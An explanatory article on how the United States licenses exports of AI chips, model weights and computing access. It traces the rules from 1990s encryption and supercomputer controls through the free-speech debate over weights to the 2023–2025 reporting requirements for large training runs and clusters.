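# Government Licences for Exporting AI Models and Computing Power

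## Export licences and what they can control in AI

Governments usually control the export of AI capability through export licences, which permit a firm to send a stated item to a stated recipient for a stated use. Exporting without a required licence is illegal. States have long required licences for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended this practice to the advanced chips that companies use to train AI models, and it has since tried, with mixed results, to extend it to the models too. The American rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

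The official case for control, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is that China uses advanced computing to modernise its armed forces and design weapons, and that its policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Critics who commented on the rule argued that revenue from China pays for American research, and that a government acting alone will alienate its allies.

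### From chips to hosted access

AI capability takes several forms before it reaches a user. A company designs a chip, a factory makes it, and an operator installs thousands of these chips in a data centre. A developer then uses the data centre for a training run, a long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well. The run produces a file of those numbers, called the model weights, which together with the model's architecture are enough to run the model. Most customers never receive the file. They have hosted access, which means they send a question over the internet to the provider's servers and get an answer back.

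A state can intervene at any of these points, with more or less control. It can let a firm proceed as long as it reports what it is doing, or make the firm wait for a decision on a licence. It can also attach conditions that the firm must meet after receiving the licence, such as finding out who its customers are and who owns them.

Chip exports are the easiest to license because chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and officials can count them. For data centres, a government can approve the operator in advance, with conditions on security and on who may use the machines. The United States calls an approved operator a validated end user. Training runs are harder to control because nothing has to cross a border while they happen. A government can require the developer to report the run, or use its controls on chips to restrict it. In January 2025, according to the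 law firm Covington, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told data-centre operators seeking advance approval that they could not train the most advanced models outside the United States and 18 close partners without its permission.

A government can require a licence to export model weights, which are files, just as it can for a blueprint. BIS created a classification for weights that same month, though the next administration declined to enforce it. Export controls on weights are harder to enforce than controls on physical goods because weights can be sent over a network. The law is least settled for services. The Commerce Department asserted power over hosted access in its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models. At the time, Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. In *Commerce Department Extends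 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have that authority.

### What counts as an export

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export happens when someone ships, carries or transmits an item from the United States to another country. A firm in Texas that ships a server to Frankfurt has exported it. A reexport moves the item from one foreign country to another, as when the Frankfurt buyer sells the server to a company in Dubai. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when the Frankfurt buyer hands the server to another German firm. The American rules still apply to the item after it leaves the United States, so a German company may need the US government's permission to sell it to another German company.

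A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing leaves the United States. If a Brazilian programmer on a work visa in Seattle reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the law treats the employer as having exported the code to Brazil. Reading counts because "release" includes visual inspection and conversation as well as handing over files.

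Universities often encounter this rule. According to University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, the rule is justified because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. Citizens, green-card holders and certain protected individuals are exempt. An AI company that employs foreign researchers outside these groups may therefore need licences for its own staff.

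Someone who knowingly passes on a password or decryption key to controlled technology needs the same permission as someone who passes on the technology itself. But a firm that sends or stores unclassified data under strong end-to-end encryption has not exported it, provided that no third party gets the means of decryption and the firm does not deliberately store the data in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its model weights on a server in Ireland without a licence.

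### Goods that US law covers

An exporter first checks whether the item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). The EAR cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. Foreign-made goods can come under the rules in two ways.

Under one rule, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for a few destinations, such as Cuba and Iran, and for some products any American content is enough.

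The other is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a factory makes the product. It matters far more for AI, because Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States but rely on factories in Taiwan to make them. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also covers items from a plant that is itself such a product, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. So US law may apply to a chip from a Taiwanese factory if one essential machine used to make it is of American design, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

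How a factory makes an item only partly determines whether the foreign direct product rule applies to it. BIS has written separate versions of the rule for Russia, Iran, supercomputers in China and particular blacklisted companies, and each names the products it covers and the destinations or buyers that trigger it. The version for advanced computing covers AI chips and the computers that contain them. It applied to a limited set of destinations until January 2025, when, according to Covington, it was extended to the whole world. The worldwide wording was still in the regulations in August 2026, as was a version for model weights, which treats the controlled chips as the plant and the weights trained on them as the product.

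An item can be subject to the EAR and still be exported to most countries without a licence. Whether it needs one depends first on its classification.

### Classifying and measuring a chip

BIS publishes a Commerce Control List with ten categories, such as electronics and computers. It divides each category into five groups: equipment, production and testing equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The matching entry for computers that contain such chips is 4A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. BIS lets exporters classify their own goods but holds them responsible for errors. It can place a new kind of item that no entry fits in a temporary category, 0Y521, while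 it decides on a permanent classification.

What puts a chip into 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for one particular step: multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers' data sheets normally include that doubling already, so in practice one takes the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the number of bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

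989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832 again. Multiplying by the bit length thus stops a manufacturer from getting a different score by quoting a different precision. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class, and the H100 is more than three times over that line. (Some weaker chips fall into it as well, if they pack enough performance into a small enough area.)

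The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted total processing performance (TPP) in October 2023. Its previous measure also multiplied bits by operations, but exporters complained that "operation" was undefined, and BIS agreed that this made the calculation ambiguous.

The new measure, TPP, also has gaps because it is a theoretical peak and leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps it run large models, but Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives it a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's. When BIS set a new threshold for sales to China in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

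TPP also measures a single chip, whereas a training run uses thousands. BIS therefore requires exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in the order when they apply for a licence. The total for a thousand H100s is about 15.8 million.

### From destination to decision

If a firm in California wants to ship that order of a thousand H100s to a cloud company in Shanghai, BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* starts from facts about the transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. The chip's classification establishes what it is. To see whether the destination triggers a licence requirement, the exporter checks the ECCN entry against a Country Chart and any special rules for the item. A 3A090.a chip needs a licence for China.

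The exporter then checks the buyer and the use. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, even with goods that other buyers in the same country can receive without one. Its rules also restrict exports for certain uses, including missiles, chemical weapons and military intelligence. Even an ordinary laptop can need a licence because of these checks. The same part of the regulations lets BIS send a company what lawyers call an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named export, without any public rule-making.

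Licence exceptions let an exporter ship without applying for a licence if it meets stated conditions. One exception allows certain less powerful chips to go to China after the exporter notifies BIS. It does not cover Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Exceptions generally do not allow exports to a forbidden buyer or for a forbidden use.

The California firm submits an application that gives the parties, the use and the total TPP, with supporting documents. BIS estimates that the basic form takes 29.7 minutes, which seems low given the evidence that must now go with it. Commerce reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the case can go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, whose members are officials of assistant-secretary rank. The committee decides by majority vote, according to BIS's *Definitions of Terms*.

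BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of export, which gives officials a starting point for their decisions. Under a presumption of approval, they need a reason to refuse a licence. The earlier policy on chips for China was a presumption of denial, under which refusal was "almost certain", according to the law firm Fenwick. Case-by-case review falls between the two.

The Shanghai order would have faced a presumption of denial before 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review, but only for shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. The same chips sent to Shanghai from a warehouse in Singapore still face a presumption of denial, as do chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

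An approved licence will probably carry obligations. Under the January 2026 policy, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from the shipment, and the customer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely. A licence holder who changes the buyer or the use without asking breaks the law. BIS can inspect goods abroad before and after shipment, but its officials have to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, so in practice they need that country's cooperation.

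The statutory penalties are heavy. The 2018 Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from exports altogether and may deter a chip distributor more than any fine.

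### Weights, code, methods and outputs

Export licensing developed around equipment and blueprints, and an AI model is neither. The EAR divide intangible items into software and "technology". BIS defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do related work such as installing or repairing it. This information can take any form, from a drawing to a conversation. The definition's examples include "models", but Mayer Brown traced the word back to at least 1996, when it was not meant to cover today's AI models.

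Two features of the definition limit its use for AI. First, information counts as technology only in relation to an item. Second, for items on the Control List, the text reproduced in University of Washington's *General Technology Note* extends control only to technology "required" for them. The EAR elsewhere narrow this to the portion peculiarly responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. A general textbook on chip design does not qualify, even if chip designers find it very useful.

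An AI developer holds at least four kinds of information, and they fit these categories unequally well:

- **Source code** is the set of human-readable instructions for training or running a model. It counts as software, and showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export. Showing that colleague object code, the version that a computer executes, is not.
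- **Weights** are numbers that no one can read as instructions, yet whoever holds them and the architecture holds the working model. BIS placed them under technology in its 2025 classification. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes the view that access to weights is probably a release of technology in any case.
- **Architecture and training methods** are the know-how: how the developer arranges the model, which data it uses and in what order. This is closest to what the word "technology" has always meant, and engineers carry much of it in their heads. But unless the know-how relates to something on the Control List, it will usually be EAR99.
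- **Outputs** are the model's answers. A poem is not technology. Working instructions for producing a controlled chip might be, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that individual outputs could fall under the EAR in this way.

Licensing a model's outputs one at a time looks unworkable, because no one can classify an answer before the model generates it. A government worried about what people can learn from a model is therefore likely to try to control access to the whole model. The dispute over the June 2026 order is about whether such access is an export.

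Under BIS's rules, most technology and software stops being subject to the EAR once it is "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. This exclusion is important for AI because many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer needs no licence for weights it has published, but might need one to send a closed-weight model of the same ability to even a single customer abroad.

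The EAR similarly exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but those results come back under the rules if a company decides to keep them proprietary. Whether a training method is subject to the EAR can therefore depend on whether its inventors plan to publish it.

BIS has narrowed the publication exclusion before. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that a computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun. BIS could try to narrow the exclusion for model weights too. That change would presumably be challenged in court, since Harvard Law Review traces the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information. A licence requirement would also come too late for copies that people abroad had already downloaded.

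## Encryption software and supercomputers in the 1990s

The special treatment of published encryption software dates from the 1990s, when the United States tried to require export licences for code that anyone could copy and for computers that got much faster every year. Officials had to keep loosening both sets of rules. The disputes led to two court opinions on whether code is speech, and lawyers now argue over how those opinions apply to model weights. They also produced detailed figures on how hard it is to trace exported computers.

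### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the State Department licensed it as a munition, under the same regulations as missiles and tanks. The government wanted American agencies to be able to keep reading other countries' messages. A department official said in a declaration, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals later quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the US government.

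Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case without charges in January 1996, by which time PGP was in use around the world.

For commercial products, the government mainly limited the length of the key. An attacker who knows no better method has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. From 1992 firms could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find a 40-bit key protecting traffic from Netscape's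 web browser.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department raised the key-length limit to 56 bits for firms that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, showed that keys of this length could be broken too, by finding one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

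American firms therefore had to sell foreigners products with encryption that a small organisation could break, or find a way around the rules. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and everyone else one with 40-bit keys. RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary to write strong encryption there. The German firm Brokat sold banks software that made up for the weak encryption in American browsers. Few exporters complained loudly. Vendors told the National Research Council that they were at the mercy of the regulators, and so had good reason to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction.

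In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of its controls on encryption exports. Firms could now export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a technical review, and programmers could post open source code if they notified the government. According to a 2002 complaint on the Politech mailing list, cryptographers still had to send software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners, and had to wait for approval if the source code was not public.

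### Bernstein and Junger

By 2000 two academics had challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he developed Snuffle, an encryption method built around a hash function, which turns an input into a short, fixed-length output. The government controlled exports of encryption but not of hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could easily make the first out of the second, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything as it stood. The State Department told him that he would need a licence to export the code, a set of English instructions for writing it, or even his academic paper about it. (It dropped its claim to the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.)

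Bernstein argued that the controls violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The Commerce rules that took effect during his case were stricter for encryption than for other software. The exclusion for published material did not apply to encryption software, and posting its code on a website counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. The exemption for printed code did not cover the same code on a floppy disk. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the decision.

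In May 1999 two of the three judges on the Ninth Circuit panel held that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. A computer cannot run source code until another program has translated it into object code. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority rejected this argument. They wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that the government should not gain power over speech just because a machine could act on it.

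Under the licensing procedure, officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", which the majority considered hardly a limit. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, a government that licenses speech must decide within a short, fixed time and allow prompt review by a court. It may also have to go to court itself to prove its case. The encryption rules had no firm deadline and no judicial review.

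The majority stressed that the holding was narrow. They wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he considered encryption source code more like a tool than speech, since most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code.

In September 1999, less than five months after the opinion was issued, the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it is not a precedent. The government then relaxed its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. No judge decided whether the new rules were constitutional. McCullagh (2003) reported that,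 by the time of the dismissal, the government had assured the court that it would not enforce parts of them.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. He also worried that the rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to the class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department told him that four of his programs were subject to the controls. It let him export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

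A district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that source code's function overshadows whatever it expresses. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), three Sixth Circuit judges unanimously reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They considered the code's function relevant only to how far the government may regulate it. For that question they pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce the harm directly and materially.

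The judges did not apply this test to encryption. They noted that national security can outweigh free speech, found the record inconclusive on whether it did here, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the rules of 2000. Their holding that source code is protected speech is still precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Under that holding, the government needs a good reason to restrict a programmer from publishing code, but the court did not decide whether a licence requirement would be constitutional.

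### Whether model weights are speech

Both courts protected source code because people read it, but nobody reads model weights in that way. The nearest equivalent to weights in the encryption cases is object code, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, relies on this difference. He argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* extends this reasoning to a law against transmitting dangerous weights. The article considers weights to express generally nothing, so such a law would regulate them for what they do. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. In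 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, even though it accepted that the program's code was speech.

On the opposing side, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", though it concedes that the point is contestable. If it is right, a law restricting them would face strict scrutiny, which would require the government to have a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a Commerce Department inquiry into open models, likewise argued that the First Amendment constrains the government's power to limit their publication and use.

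*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) defends the related claim that a model's outputs are speech. This helps the case for weights less than it may seem to, because a printing press also produces speech without being speech itself. But a government that required publishers to get a licence for each press would certainly have a First Amendment problem, so the argument still has some force.

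The functional view looks stronger when a company delivers closed weights to a foreign customer as a product than when a researcher publishes a small model so that others can examine how it works. Some researchers study weights directly, and for them the file can convey a result that no written description would. Judge Nelson allowed for a similar distinction in his dissent. He thought the encryption rules as a whole should stand, but that Bernstein might still win on the facts of his own case because he was using code to explain an idea.

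Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is an obvious guide to what those protections might be. Officials would need definite criteria for refusing a licence and a deadline that they could not avoid by referring the case to a higher authority, and a rejected applicant would need quick access to a judge.

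American export law provides for little judicial review. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted at the time of *Bernstein* that exporters could get into court almost only by claiming a violation of constitutional rights. The 2018 Act still exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies.

It is also less clear now how much procedure the Constitution requires. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme does not need all the safeguards in *Freedman*, but does need adequate standards and effective court review. A licence requirement based on a model's capabilities may or may not count as content-neutral.

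Vagle's approach still seems a sensible precaution. A licensing scheme with these protections would be more likely to survive if a court decided that weights are speech, and the government would lose fairly little if the court decided otherwise. The main drawback is that officials would have less time to judge whether a model was dangerous, and they could not recall open weights that they had wrongly approved.

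If weights are speech, good procedure would not be enough, because the government would also have to justify each refusal with evidence of harm. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One possible route is the exception for publications that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. The government did not argue that Snuffle met this standard, but it might well argue that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon does.

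### Supercomputers and the four country tiers

The controls on supercomputers raised no free-speech question. Commerce rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP, like the TPP of an AI chip, was a theoretical peak.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, a method to which BIS returned for AI chips in 2025. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the policy through a series of reports titled *Export Controls*. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) gives the original limits:

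| Tier | Countries | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya | Exports essentially prohibited |

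Exporters to tier 3 countries had to work out whether the buyer was civilian, and this went wrong almost at once. In 1997 American firms sent several computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China.

Congress responded in November 1997 with two requirements. Exporters had to notify Commerce before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a tier 3 country, whether or not it had needed a licence.

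### Notices and checks

The GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices of proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999, more than half of them for China. Agencies let 828 of the sales proceed and objected to 101; the other nine notices were returned as incomplete. Of the 101 licence applications that followed the objections, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. The process therefore stopped about 9 percent of the proposed exports in their original form, though some exporters cancelled the application and sold the customer a machine below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

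Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had earlier received American computers without a licence. GAO took this as evidence that the notices were identifying suspect buyers. Commerce replied that the nine cases were only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports.

The checks after delivery went much worse. Exporters reported shipping 390 computers in the first year, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent. It checked 21 of 33 in Russia and 42 of 82 in Israel, but only 1 of 191 in China. The Chinese government, citing its sovereignty, did not allow such visits until June 1998. It then allowed them under certain conditions, but 82 computers did not qualify because they had been shipped without a Chinese end-user certificate, which Commerce did not require until early 1999.

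Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but this meant only that an official had seen each computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its permitted use. The completed checks also covered almost none of the computers in China, the largest destination. One check that Commerce had not yet completed found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

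GAO described the staff time that the checks took but did not estimate their cost. Agents typically travelled in pairs for two or three weeks at a time, and in fiscal year 1998 they made two trips to Russia and one each to Israel, Egypt and India. Commerce complained that this work took staff away from investigations, but when GAO asked for examples, the department could not name any other check it had missed as a result.

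The Commerce Department did little with the results of the checks. In January 2004, another of the GAO's *Export Controls* reports found that the checks gave limited assurance about how buyers were using exported goods, and that a company could fail a check and still get a licence later.

### Rising thresholds and linked machines

Meanwhile the administration kept raising the level at which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a licence. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records the last of these increases:

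| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in six years. Officials were trying to keep it above the performance of ordinary business computers, which they considered impossible to control once they were sold in large numbers. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 early the next year, so the administration set the threshold at 28,000. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for GAO, criticised the administration for relying on manufacturers' stated plans instead of actual sales. Any fixed threshold is likely to become outdated in a similar way, including the 10^26 training operations that BIS later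 chose for model weights.

The law required the President to justify each increase in the threshold by addressing every significant military use of the computers it released from control. The GAO found that the August 2000 justification covered 22 applications, although a study sponsored by Defense and Commerce had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on computers between the old and new thresholds. Defense officials said they lacked the resources to do their own review.

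A more basic problem was that the limit applied to each machine, so buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster and divide a large calculation among them without needing a licence for any of the parts. By May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, two and a half times the limit that the President set fifteen months later. If one simply adds up the ratings, about twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 would have been enough. One research centre in India already had a cluster, and another Indian facility, which was on the Entity List, was advertising its own design. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

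A better formula than MTOPS would not have solved the problem of clusters built from uncontrolled parts. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the machine could retrieve data from memory. Commerce's technical advisers examined three alternative measures, but none dealt with such clusters. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective and recommended that a panel of experts reconsider it. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the matter but gave GAO no evidence of this.

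BIS's present rules only partly address the problem. A licence application must state the total TPP of the order, but whether a chip is controlled still depends on that chip alone. Clusters also had disadvantages that the MTOPS figures did not measure. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a vendor's software, its operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. A foreign weapons laboratory therefore still needed some skilled labour to get around the per-machine limit, though the officials also said China and India had people who could build such systems.

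## US reporting rules for large models and clusters, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report their activities, whether or not they exported anything. The companies did not need permission for these activities, and the order did not give officials the power to object. By contrast, when exporters of supercomputers filed notices in the late 1990s, any of several agencies could object and force them to apply for a licence.

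### What reporting gives a government

BIS argued in a September 2024 proposal that it needed the reports mostly to assess military supply (Federal Register, 2024). American makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI, and BIS wanted to know how many companies could supply them with more capable models, how reliable those models were, and how well the developers protected them from attack. It also wanted developers to report any dangerous capabilities they found in their own tests, so that the government could prepare for adversaries who used such models.

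A licensing office learns some of this too, but only from companies that need a licence. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access only to Americans exports nothing, so it does not need one. Setting the threshold too low also does less harm with reports than with licences, because companies fill in some unnecessary forms but the government does not hold up harmless business. This was a good reason to start with reports in 2023, when officials could not know which models would turn out to be dangerous. A duty to report also avoids the main problem in *Bernstein*, since nobody has to wait for permission to publish, though compelled disclosure can raise its own First Amendment questions.

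Reporting rules may leave the government unable to act on what it learns. Suppose a developer had reported that its new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might have tried to restrict exports of the weights with an is-informed letter, but the reporting rules gave it no power to delay the model's release in the United States. BIS's announcement called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposal contained no standards that a model had to meet.

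Officials would also have depended on companies to report accurately. The proposal let BIS ask follow-up questions but did not provide for routine inspections. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary channel for reports from company staff and third parties, which BIS could have compared with the official reports.

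### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. The section also applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

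A developer cannot be sure before training what a model will be able to do, but it can estimate how many operations the training will take. The order therefore set thresholds in operations, which applied until the Commerce Department defined its own. BIS proposed to change some of them in September 2024:

| | Executive order, 2023 | BIS proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
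| Training run mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Network linking the machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location of the machines | One data centre | No condition |

Both versions counted linked machines together, unlike the supercomputer rules of the 1990s. BIS dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so its version would also have covered a cluster spread over several buildings if the network between them was fast enough.

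Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from intruders. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Cluster owners had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

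The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The Act allows the government to demand information from companies, a power BIS regularly uses to survey industries. Commerce had 90 days to act. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

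### The proposal for quarterly reports

The September 2024 proposal would have made this survey a permanent quarterly requirement. Each quarter, a company above either threshold would have emailed BIS a notice of its large training runs and clusters, including any planned for the six months after the notice was due. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

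The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

### From cluster to model in 29 days

The two thresholds are closely related. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40 percent of their peak during training. (This percentage is called utilisation.) The time needed to reach the model threshold is:

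time = operations needed ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

= 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4)

= 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19)

= 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster's combined peak is 100,000 × 10^15, or 10^20, operations a second, which is the reporting threshold for clusters. So an owner whose cluster has just reached it can produce a reportable model about a month later.

A company could start and finish a month-long training run between two quarterly notices. It had to report planned runs too, but it might decide on the run only after sending a notice. Even if it reported the run on the day training began, it had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, by which time the model would exist. A data centre takes much longer to plan and build, so its owner was far more likely to report it in advance. If a company's notice of April 15 included a cluster due to open in mid-September, BIS would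 know about six months ahead that a model above the threshold could appear in mid-October.

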